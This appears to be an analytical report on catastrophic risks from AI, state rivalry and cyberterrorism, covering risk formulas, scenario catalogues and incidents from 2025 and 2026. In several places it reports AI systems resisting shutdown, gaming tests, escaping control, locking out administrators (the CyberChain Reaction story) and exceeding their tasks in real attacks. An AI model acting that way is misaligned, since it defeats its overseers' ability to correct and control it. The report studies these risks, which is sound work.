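# Civilisation-scale risks from AI, great-power rivalry and cyberterrorism: the scenarios and how they have been assessed

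## The terms, the actors and the scale of the harms

Several potentially catastrophic dangers are older than artificial intelligence (AI). Large states compete for military and economic advantage. Electricity grids, banks and water systems depend on networked computers that outsiders sometimes break into. Terrorist groups look for ways to kill people or frighten governments. Governments, insurers, research institutes and specialist testers of AI systems have tried to assess how AI changes these dangers and how bad the results could be. They rarely use the same terms, and they mean very different things by "catastrophic".

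*Civilisation-scale* harm kills millions of people or disables the basic functions of several large countries for a long time. A *failure mode* is a distinct causal route from some trigger to large-scale harm. Six of them recur in the scenarios that researchers and officials have put forward:

- In an *infrastructure outage*, an attack stops power, water, payments or communications across a region or country for days or longer.
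- *Runaway malware* is self-spreading code that damages data on systems far beyond its intended targets, as the NotPetya malware did in 2017.
- In *mass-casualty terrorism*, a non-state group uses AI to help it kill thousands of people or more.
- *Inadvertent escalation* turns an incident into a war that neither state sought.
- In a *preventive attack*, a state strikes a rival's AI programme to stop it gaining a decisive lead.
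- *Uncontrolled agents* are AI systems that cause the damage without any person having ordered it. An agent, in this sense, is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision.

The modes differ in how much of the harm anyone intends. A terrorist group intends the deaths it causes, people who release malware that spreads out of control usually intend only a fraction of the damage, and two governments that slide into a war intend none of it. One mode can also trigger another. For example, a blackout during a border crisis could lead to a war.

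### Rivalry, networks and terrorism

Rivalry between states motivates the actors in many of these scenarios. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the think tank the Federation of American Scientists, draws on workshops with more than 300 participants. It describes major powers that fear technological surprise and feel pressure to adopt AI quickly when a rival seems to be moving fast. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which is building up its own suppliers in response. A government that expects to lose this contest has reasons to spy on its rival's laboratories, and perhaps to sabotage them.

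Rivalry also restrains states, since each can retaliate against the other's cities and economy. That restraint depends on *attribution*, or establishing who carried out an attack. States can deliberately make attribution harder. They work through contractors, volunteer hackers and criminal proxies, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that this gives them plausible deniability.

The most dangerous targets of cyberattacks are usually *operational technology*, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, covers programmable systems that interact with the physical environment, including building automation and transport systems as well as industrial controls. An intruder in a utility's billing system can steal records or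 delay invoices, but one who reaches its operational technology may be able to open a breaker or add too much of a treatment chemical to the water supply. Replacing damaged machinery also takes longer than restoring corrupted files.

Terrorist groups are the hardest actors to deter through retaliation. Many hold no territory and run no economy that a victim could threaten, and some of their members expect to die. They differ from other actors only in degree, because a group that governs a town or depends on a state sponsor has something to lose.

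Researchers have never agreed on what *cyberterrorism* covers. This report uses the word for an attack on computer systems by a non-state group, for political or ideological ends, that is meant to cause serious harm or fear. According to E-International Relations, some authors keep the word for attacks against computer infrastructure, while others apply it to any mixture of digital technology and irregular conflict, including planning a bombing online. *What is cyberterrorism?* (Jarvis and Macdonald, 2015) surveyed 118 researchers on the definition, including whether a specific one is needed. Only 58% of respondents considered cyberterrorism an important security threat, according to a summary on an LSE blog. *Cyberterrorism Today?* (Macdonald, Jarvis and Lavis, 2022) reported on a second survey, from 2017, and found that views were converging on the core characteristics, although disagreement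 about the concept continued. Both surveys predate today's AI systems, so they provide little evidence about the present threat. The narrow definition is useful because it distinguishes a group that breaks into a power company from a group that asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen. The two need different skills, and different evidence is relevant to each.

### Four ways in which AI can enter

AI can make weak actors stronger. Researchers call this gain *uplift*, meaning how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found therefore provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides uplift in cyberattacks into three kinds. Efficacy uplift raises the probability that an attack succeeds, volume uplift raises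 the number of attacks, and target uplift lets actors attack larger and better-defended victims.

Strong actors can use the same technology to work on a greater scale. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that cyber weapons have almost always been tactical, despite their reputation as strategic instruments. He gives three reasons: attackers could not confidently predict the effects of an attack, they had to work through complex classification rules, and they could not assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. If AI agents can do specialists' work, the shortage of experts will be the first of these constraints to ease, and it will ease most for states that already have the access, intelligence and infrastructure.

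Third, AI in sensors, command systems and cyber operations gives officials less time to interpret an event, deliberate and respond. The Federation of American Scientists adds that outsiders cannot easily verify how a rival's military uses AI, or whether a human really controls it. In a crisis, each side may therefore act on its worst guess about the other's systems, so an exaggerated capability could do as much harm as a real one.

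Finally, AI systems may cause harm that nobody told them to cause. In controlled experiments, models with broad goals have sometimes manipulated the conditions of a test or resisted being shut down. Critics reply that many of these experiments used artificial settings and prompts that invited the behaviour, and that what a model can do under special conditions is weak evidence of what it will do in ordinary use. Interactions between several agents can also produce an unstable result, even when each agent behaves as intended.

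### Ranking the attackers

Whether uplift matters depends on the skill and resources an attacker already has, which are ranked in *actor tiers*. The most widely adopted scale comes from RAND, an American research organisation, which devised it in 2024 for a study of how to protect AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its five tiers, which are labelled OC for "operational capacity".

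| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies; also insiders |
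| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The tiers describe operations rather than organisations. A leading state can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserves OC5 for a handful of cases. Comparing budgets understates the gap between the upper tiers and the rest, because states also have legal cover, intercepted communications and access built up over decades. A terrorist group with $10 million would lack most of these.

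RAND's researchers acknowledge that a single scale simplifies. OC3 is the most awkward tier. It groups a disgruntled senior employee with an external criminal syndicate because defending against either takes similar investment. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5 attackers, whose record is mostly secret. The scale measures the capacity to steal from a technology company, but causing lasting physical damage to a grid takes engineering knowledge that headcount and budget indicate only roughly.

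### The usual formula for risk

Analysts combine these elements in a *threat model*, a structured account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, how likely it is and how large it would be. The simplest version is a product that US security agencies have used for years and that the Federation of American Scientists adopted in May 2026:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses, in institutions as well as machines, that let a threat do damage. Consequence is the resulting harm. When these are quantified, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. With a 10% chance of an attack in a given year, a 30% chance of success and a loss of $100 billion, the expected loss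 is 0.1 × 0.3 × $100 billion, or $3 billion a year.

The formula helps identify remedies. Polio vaccination worked largely by reducing vulnerability, while arms-control treaties limited consequences by capping arsenals. The formula's main omission is dependence between the factors. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) lists the failure to adjust for correlation as one of its defects, and an invented example shows how much this can matter. In the example, half of all years are calm, with a 2% chance of attack, a 10% chance that an attack succeeds and a $10 billion loss if it does. The other half are crisis years, when the figures are 20%, 50% and $100 billion. Multiplying the three averages (11%, 30% and $55 billion) gives an expected loss of about $1.8 billion a year. Calculating the expected loss for each kind of year and then averaging gives about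 $5 billion, almost three times as much, because the high values occur together. AI could make them occur together more often, since the same advance may strengthen attackers, complicate the systems under attack and leave less time to contain a failure.

Unlike earthquakes, attackers can change their plans in response to what they learn. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine a terrorist choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with 60%. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can spend the whole budget on one plan, cutting its toll to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the toll of either plan to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts plan B and puts the whole budget there. But suppose the terrorist can find out in advance whether B will work. He uses B the 60% of the time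 that it will, and otherwise switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Defending B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The "threat" term therefore depends on what the terrorist can learn before acting, which cheap AI research assistance would plausibly change.

The Federation of American Scientists breaks threat down further, into intent multiplied by capability. Taken literally, this formula gives a score of zero to harm that nobody intends, which excludes uncontrolled agents and most inadvertent escalation. However, the think tank treats the formula as a heuristic and warns that weak oversight of a powerful AI system, a vulnerability, could turn the system itself into a threat. For intentional attacks, Murray and colleagues improve on the formula by splitting threat into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes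 in a year, which distinguishes an increase in attackers from an increase in how often each one attempts an attack.

### A ladder of harm

The consequence term varies more than the others, so a fixed scale helps. The table compares four levels of loss with annual world output, rounded to $120 trillion. The last column converts each loss into an equivalent number of deaths at $10 million per death, slightly below the values US regulators use to weigh the benefits of safety rules.

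| Loss | Share of a year's world output | Equivalent in world output | Deaths of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.008% | About 45 minutes | 1,000 |
| $100 billion | 0.08% | About 7 hours | 10,000 |
| $1 trillion | 0.8% | About 3 days | 100,000 |
| $10 trillion | 8% | About a month | 1 million |

Common estimates put NotPetya on the lowest rung, and a modelled attack on the electricity grid reaches the $100 billion rung. The deaths column shows how many deaths are treated as equivalent to each dollar loss, not how many people a particular event would kill. Malware can destroy billions of dollars' worth of data and kill almost nobody. Covid-19, by contrast, killed many people relative to its economic damage. World output shrank by about 3% in 2020, while the World Health Organization put excess deaths over 2020 and 2021 at nearly 15 million. Each scenario therefore needs separate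 figures for deaths and economic losses. Civilisation-scale harm begins around the top of the ladder or above it.

Many official thresholds are much lower. California's 2025 law on advanced AI counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It makes sense to regulate at these levels, since a society need not wait for millions of deaths before it acts. But $1 billion is a ten-thousandth of the top rung, and evidence that AI makes a "catastrophe" in California's sense more likely may have very little bearing on the survival of whole countries.

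### Weighing the evidence

Analysts have no record of civilisation-scale AI disasters from which to calculate frequencies, so they use *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for collecting numerical judgements from experts, and indirect evidence such as tests, smaller incidents and exercises. A *likelihood ratio* expresses how strongly such evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

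The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has raised the problem that officials who find foreign malware on a sensitive system may be unable to tell whether it is there for spying or to prepare a later attack. Suppose they initially put the probability of attack preparation at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then discover that the code can change the settings of pumps. If 60% of attack preparations would include such a function and only 20% of spying operations would, the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. The discovery more than doubles the probability of attack preparation, but spying is still more likely. If the function were equally common in both kinds of operation, the ratio would be 1 and the discovery would not change the probability.

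## Lists of scenarios and maps of how they unfold

Someone has to state a hypothesis before evidence can raise or lower its probability. Researchers and officials have therefore put considerable effort into compiling catalogues of scenarios, and many of these catalogues appeared in 2025. Some sort dangers into types, others consist of short stories about the future, and one gives a dollar figure for stories that other people wrote. The compilers chose their entries for different reasons, so what it means for a danger to be included or left out can vary from list to list.

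### Six risks and seven dimensions

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, examines six risks that researchers commonly discuss: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; offensive cyber operations; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Leading AI companies typically test their models for capabilities relevant to the first three. Chin added the other three because they work differently and because more people now regard them as credible. Chin sets the threshold for a catastrophe at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, which is close to civilisation-scale harm.

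Chin then profiles each risk on seven dimensions:

- intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the AI causes harm by succeeding at something or by failing
- entity: whether the harm comes from humans, AI systems or both together
- polarity: whether one agent causes it or several agents interact
- linearity: whether causes follow one another in a simple chain or through feedback loops and cascades
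- reach: whether the harm falls mainly on those involved or spills over to others
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect

The profiles help match remedies to risks. Checking customers' identities, for example, works against intentional misuse in general, whether the customer wants a pathogen or malware.

They also reveal gaps. Six of the dimensions have two values and "entity" has three, which makes 3 × 2⁶ = 192 possible profiles. Chin leaves some dimensions "variable", but even if that counts as every possible value, the six risks cover only about 40 profiles. Many of the rest describe nothing plausible, but one fits NotPetya, a deliberate attack whose damage cascaded to companies that had no part in the conflict. Chin's profile for cyber offence is linear, with harm confined mainly to those involved, so it doesn't cover runaway malware.

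Some of the coding is doubtful. Chin classes CBRN harm as confined mainly to those involved, yet a pandemic would kill people with no connection to the attacker or the AI. Chin also gives a biological attack and a cyberattack by humans identical profiles, although they need very different defences. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that the six risks are not exhaustive. The historical comparisons are much smaller than the catastrophes they illustrate. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and the Stuxnet worm reportedly disabled about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. These cases show that the mechanisms can work, but not that they could kill millions of people.

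### Futures for the world order

In the RAND paper *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre and Predd list five problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could create. RAND's researchers generally take AGI to mean AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The problems are "wonder weapons" that give one state a sudden decisive advantage, slower shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who gain the ability to build weapons of mass destruction, artificial agents that threaten global security, and instability between states. The list provides a vocabulary for comparing strategies but gives no probabilities. Artificial agents are the least familiar of the five to defence planners. The Washington Times (2025) reported RAND's warning that an AGI skilled in programming might escape its confines, act across computer networks against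 its designers' intentions and, at the extreme, resist being turned off.

Another RAND team, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), wrote complete scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They reviewed the literature, drafted the scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They arranged the scenarios in a grid. One axis shows whether several actors race closely to develop AGI or one actor leads. The other shows whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts.

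If there are several developers, the four outcomes are a leading coalition of democracies; a second Cold War between the United States and China; a "Wild Frontier", in which cheap AGI shifts power from states to companies, criminals and radicals; and a "Corked Bottle", in which a serious AI accident leads to a restrictive treaty. If there is one leader, the four outcomes are American dominance like that of the 1990s; Chinese dominance; an "AGI Coup" by systems that collude and escape human control; and "Mushroom Cloud Computing", in which China takes radical action because it fears an American lead will be permanent.

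The method behind these stories draws on assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for planning under great uncertainty. Planners identify the assumptions on which a plan depends and choose signposts, meaning observable signs that an assumption is failing. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, one assumption is that controlling a few key points in the AI supply chain is enough to stop a rival's programme. Taiwan's chip factories are the obvious candidate. If such control is not enough, Pavel and colleagues expect AGI to spread among many actors, which would bring different dangers. A useful signpost would be a developer training a leading model without the restricted chips.

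Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, and assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world. They warn that most of their interviewees were AI experts, so the scenarios may reproduce those experts' blind spots. The two axes also influence each other, because export controls can concentrate development and cheap training methods can disperse it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, likewise sets aside whether and when AGI will emerge. Both studies' conclusions depend on AGI emerging, so they carry less weight for readers who doubt that it will.

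*AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a one-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. The paper presents its findings as preliminary.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, combined expert consultation with *morphological analysis*, a systematic way of generating scenarios. Analysts first choose the most important parameters and list their possible values. They then form every combination, remove those that contradict themselves, and select a few contrasting ones to write up. Suppose, for illustration, that AI progress can stall, continue or accelerate; there can be one, a few or many leading developers; governments can cooperate, compete or race neck and neck; and AI systems either stay under control or do not. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. If the analysts rule out AI escaping control when progress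 has stalled, 45 remain. Ruling out a neck-and-neck race with only one leading developer leaves 40.

Authors who work through such a grid have to consider combinations they might never have thought of. But the 40 remaining combinations are not equally likely, and their number depends on how the categories are divided. Splitting "a few developers" into "two" and "three to five", for example, would raise it. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, says in *The future of AI* that it selected its five futures partly for plausibility and partly for variety, so that policymakers could test one policy against all of them. They range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI.

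### The geopolitical pathway, step by step

The RAND scenarios start from broad conditions and describe where they lead. Chin breaks each risk into a *hazard* (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence, and then draws a flowchart of the steps between them. This supplies the order of events, which a product of threat, vulnerability and consequence leaves out. The geopolitical pathway runs as follows:

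AI race → heightened tension → triggering event → war

The pathway begins when governments try to develop AI ahead of their rivals. A mutual limit on development would interrupt it there. The treaty in the Corked Bottle scenario sets such a limit, with international monitoring of data centres, but the monitoring is patchy, the United States and China suspect each other, and both go on funding the work they promised to restrict.

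The race then raises tension. For Chin, this unstable environment is the hazard, and unlike most of the others, it benefits nobody. A model that is good at biology, for example, can help to develop medicines as well as weapons. Governments could reduce the tension by revealing more about the AI they are building, or through "Track Two" diplomacy, in which unofficial experts from each side meet. Pavel and colleagues suggest both measures for their second Cold War scenario.

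The next step is a trigger, which Chin says could be any event, even a minor one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reproduce an example by Kalra and Boudreaux of RAND in which an American AI system misinterprets Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones to jam communications. Nobody dies, but China responds rapidly and both sides mobilise more AI-directed forces. Requiring a person to approve any launch could prevent this trigger. If the drones had already taken off, an immediate admission that the launch was an error might stop the response.

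In the last step, the incident becomes a war. Leaders can still decline to retaliate, and may do so because they fear the other side's weapons. In the Cold War, which Chin offers as the historical precedent, the rivalry intensified proxy wars in countries such as Vietnam and Afghanistan, but the two superpowers did not go to war with each other.

Chin looks for countermeasures mainly in managing relations between states, and considers measures aimed at AI development less relevant. That seems right for the later steps but less convincing for the first, where a treaty or export controls would directly affect how fast and where companies develop AI. The trigger is the least informative step, because if any event can start a war, the pathway cannot help an analyst distinguish a dangerous incident from the many that do not lead to war.

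### Costing scenarios with past disasters

Chin does not estimate how large any of the harms would be. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues try to estimate this for scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They reviewed 130 works and applied three filters. A scenario had to include an explanation of how its outcome came about, fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and have an outcome concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Forty scenarios passed the first two filters and 12 passed all three. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others are a war, a theft of billions of dollars, a prolonged economic collapse and an email assistant that makes its users anxious and distrustful.

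Stix and colleagues used an existing estimate for the same or a similar event in half of the scenarios, and made rough calculations of their own for the rest. In one scenario, an AI helps terrorist groups release biological weapons that throw the world into chaos. For this they used the cost of Covid-19, $14.4 trillion. For the war that begins with the jamming drones, they averaged two estimates of the economic damage from a conflict over Taiwan, $1 trillion and $10 trillion, to get $5.5 trillion, which excludes the direct costs of fighting.

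"CyberChain Reaction", also by Kalra and Boudreaux, is a story about a defensive AI that paralyses the systems it protects. The AI reduces the number of security incidents, and organisations in many sectors depend on it by 2027. In 2028 it starts to treat human delay as a security risk. It locks administrators out and responds to shutdown attempts as if they were attacks. Hospitals, ports and other infrastructure slow drastically, and engineers struggle to remove the AI because it is embedded in firmware and backups.

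Stix and colleagues compare CyberChain Reaction with a severe hurricane that strikes the entire United States at once. Hurricane Maria did about $90 billion of damage to Puerto Rico in 2017, equal to 87% of the island's GDP. The same share of US GDP ($29.18 trillion) is $25.4 trillion, their upper estimate. They scale up the damage from Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey in 2012, to get a lower estimate of $1.28 trillion. Their figure for CyberChain Reaction is the average of the two, $13.3 trillion.

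Stix and colleagues estimate an average cost of $2.26 trillion for a different story by Kalra and Boudreaux, in which AI systems that manage electricity grids impose blackouts. They assume that 5% to 15% of demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months, at a cost of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. They print the lower bound as $0.82 billion, but it should be $820 billion, since about 82 million megawatt-hours go unmet at $10,000 each. Only the corrected figure produces their average.

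The estimate for CyberChain Reaction is fragile. The higher hurricane figure is 20 times the lower one and dominates the average. A geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by large multiples, would give about $5.7 trillion. Maria also destroyed homes and power lines, whereas a software lockout would leave most of them standing. On the other hand, Puerto Rico could get help from the mainland, while a country paralysed everywhere at once would have to look abroad. The error bars on the published graph are 50% confidence intervals, which do not capture these doubts. With only two estimates, the usual formula gives an interval that runs from one to the other. It also assumes a random sample, but researchers picked these two disasters because they resembled the scenario.

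The estimates also depend heavily on the value placed on a life. For the worse of the two pandemics, Stix and colleagues assume that 2 to 2.8 billion people die and value each life at $50,000, following a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner. Their estimate is $120 trillion, nine times the cost of CyberChain Reaction. At $10 million per life, as in the ladder of harm, 2 billion deaths alone would come to $20,000 trillion. The pandemic would still be the costlier scenario, but by a factor of more than 1,000 instead of nine.

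The requirement for a cost also shapes the list, excluding 28 of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Stix and colleagues note that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is easy to calculate. Their sample therefore cannot be used to estimate how often loss of control would end in extinction.

### Which failure modes recur

The table sorts the entries of four catalogues by failure mode. It omits the Centre for Future Generations' five futures because they describe different overall courses of AI development rather than list harms.

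| Failure mode | Chin: six risks | Mitre and Predd: five problems | Pavel and colleagues: eight scenarios | Stix and colleagues: 12 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure outage | Cyber offence | Possible effect of a wonder weapon | In the background of two scenarios | Two, caused by uncontrolled agents rather than attackers |
| Runaway malware | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry; in one story an AI copies itself to steal money |
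| Mass-casualty terrorism | CBRN | Non-experts with weapons of mass destruction | Partly, in the Wild Frontier | One, instigated by an AI |
| Inadvertent escalation | Geopolitical risk | Instability | Second Cold War | One, started by an AI's error |
| Preventive attack | No separate entry | Part of instability | Mushroom Cloud Computing | No entry |
| Uncontrolled agents | Sudden and gradual loss of control | Artificial agents | AGI Coup | All 12, by design |

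Uncontrolled agents and inadvertent escalation appear in all four catalogues. Only one gives preventive attack its own scenario, and none does so for runaway malware. Runaway malware has already caused billions of dollars of damage, whereas no AI system has taken over a government. Malware may lack its own scenario because the compilers counted it as a kind of cyberattack or were looking for dangers that only advanced AI makes possible, and neither reason suggests that it is unlikely.

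A scenario's appearance in several catalogues is also weak evidence for it, because the catalogues share sources and so are not independent. For example, Pavel and colleagues cite *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo and others, to illustrate how AI systems might collude, and Stix and colleagues include its ending among their four extinction scenarios.

Catalogues are better for showing how risks combine. Chin imagines an AI race that leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on a rival's autonomous weapons. A government that assigned cyber defence, arms control and AI safety to separate offices could prepare for each part of that sequence and still fail to anticipate how they would combine.

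The detail that makes such a sequence useful to planners can also make it seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher figures, although both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

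The same thing can happen with a pathway. Suppose each of the four steps in Chin's geopolitical pathway has a 60% chance of happening if the previous steps have happened. Every step is more likely than not, but the whole sequence has a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. Specifying that the trigger is a jamming drone near Taiwan would make it much lower still.

Readers can also underestimate a risk because the scenarios for it seem strange. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A failure mode may be fairly likely even if each scenario leading to it is unlikely, because the probabilities of separate scenarios add up. Twenty mutually exclusive routes to war with a 0.5% chance each would together make a 10% chance of war, and readers of a catalogue that listed only one of them would not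 learn about the other 19.

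## What has happened so far: attacks and accidents on record

Hackers sabotaged water systems, food shops and reportedly a power plant in 2025 and 2026, and AI systems broke into companies that their testers had not meant them to attack. None of the cases in the table below led to a reported death. The attack on French refrigerators in October 2026 caused tens of millions of euros in damage, at most about a hundredth of the lowest rung on the ladder of harm. Small cases like these are still the most direct evidence of how larger harm could happen.

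The last column deserves the most attention, because commentators often credit AI with attacks in which nobody has shown that it played any part.

| Date | Target | Physical effect | Suspected actor and confidence | Evidence that AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Small dam in Norway | Valve open for four hours | Pro-Russian hackers; public attribution by Norway's security services | None reported |
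| September 2025 | About 30 companies and government agencies | None; espionage | Chinese state-sponsored group; high confidence, from the AI developer alone | Strong: the developer's own records |
| January 2026 | Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico | None; the intruder did not reach the controls | Unidentified | Strong: findings of two security companies |
| July 2026 | Over 100 US water facilities | Pressure changes; precautionary boil-water notices | Iranian hackers suspected; formal attribution lacking when analysts reviewed the attacks | None shown |
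| July 2026 | UK power plant | Four-day shutdown | Iran-backed hackers, according to a newspaper | None shown |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face, a host of AI models and data | None reported | OpenAI's own agents; confirmed by OpenAI | Certain: AI agents carried out the attack |
| August 2026 (date of warning) | Siemens controllers in the US | None reported | Not named | Official statement without published proof |
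| October 2026 | About 700 French food businesses; small hydroelectric plants | Spoiled food; at least 15 fires | Iranian military unit; formal attribution by France, denied by Iran | None confirmed |
| November 2026 | Food businesses in at least 11 European countries | Spoiled food | Unattributed | None found |

### Cases with documented use of AI

The clearest case of AI doing most of an attacker's work comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In November 2025 it reported that a group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of decisions. Claude sometimes made mistakes, in which it listed login details that did not work or presented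 public information as a stolen secret.

Anthropic could read its own model's records, so there is little reason to doubt that the attackers used AI. Its attribution of the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group is harder to judge, because the company published few technical details that outsiders could check. The campaign was espionage, which can succeed without any knowledge of how to damage a machine.

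An intruder came closer to physical equipment in a campaign against several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The security companies Dragos and Gambit Security investigated the campaign. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore networks, obtain passwords and build tools, including a 17,000-line program. Claude identified a gateway near the utility's operational technology as a valuable target, apparently without being asked to look for one, and searched for a way through. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* dates this attempt to January 2026.

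The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the controls. It also found no new methods of attacking industrial systems. The models helped the intruder use publicly available methods faster. The case is good evidence that the intruder used AI and some evidence that AI sped up the work, but it is not evidence that AI can get an attacker from an office network into industrial controls.

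On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) reported in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that unnamed attackers were searching the internet for poorly protected Siemens controllers and targeting them with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is a small computer that runs equipment such as a pump or a valve. The scripts can both read and change a controller's data and program. The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals and food.

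The agencies report no damage, but judge that the attackers are probably exploring their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to attack such equipment, but they give no measurements and don't explain how they know that AI generated the scripts. They may have intelligence that they can't publish, but for now outsiders have to rely on the agencies' word.

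Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, is more worried about what comes next. He told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, that the activity was the first half of an operation to cause physical effects, and that the second half takes little effort once the first is complete. The intruder in the Monterrey case did much of the preparation and still failed, which is a reason for caution about his claim. But the Siemens controllers in the warning can often be reached directly from the internet, so an attacker may not need to cross an office network.

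Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese state-sponsored groups using AI could launch more than twice as many cyberattacks as before, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The finding came from Taiwanese researchers, who said the groups mostly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is cheap to run and less likely than its rivals to refuse malicious requests. This would be what Murray and colleagues call volume uplift. However, more staff or new orders from above could also increase the number of attacks, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes from AI.

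### Sabotage without proven use of AI

The attacks on American water systems in July 2026 are the most common example of AI-assisted sabotage, but the evidence for AI's role in them is thin. The Center for AI Safety counts more than 100 facilities, 30 of them in Minnesota, while Greig reports dozens of utilities in at least 12 states. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the intruders affected water pressure in some towns and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so even the higher count is about 0.2% of them.

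TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports signs of Iranian involvement in Minnesota while the United States was at war with Iran. CyberAv3ngers, a group that Western governments tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed some of the attacks. But when the American think tank CSIS reviewed them, nobody had formally attributed all of them to Iran, according to Tabnak's *وقتی آب و برق هم به میدان جنگ سایبری میآیند* (2026). Tabnak, an Iranian outlet, has an interest in stressing such doubts, though the point it relays comes from CSIS.

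The claim that AI played a role in the water attacks rests mainly on the August warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) says the activity in that warning is likely connected to the water attacks, and both involved similar controllers. Even if the same people were responsible for both, they might have sabotaged the water systems without AI in July and started using AI-generated scripts afterwards.

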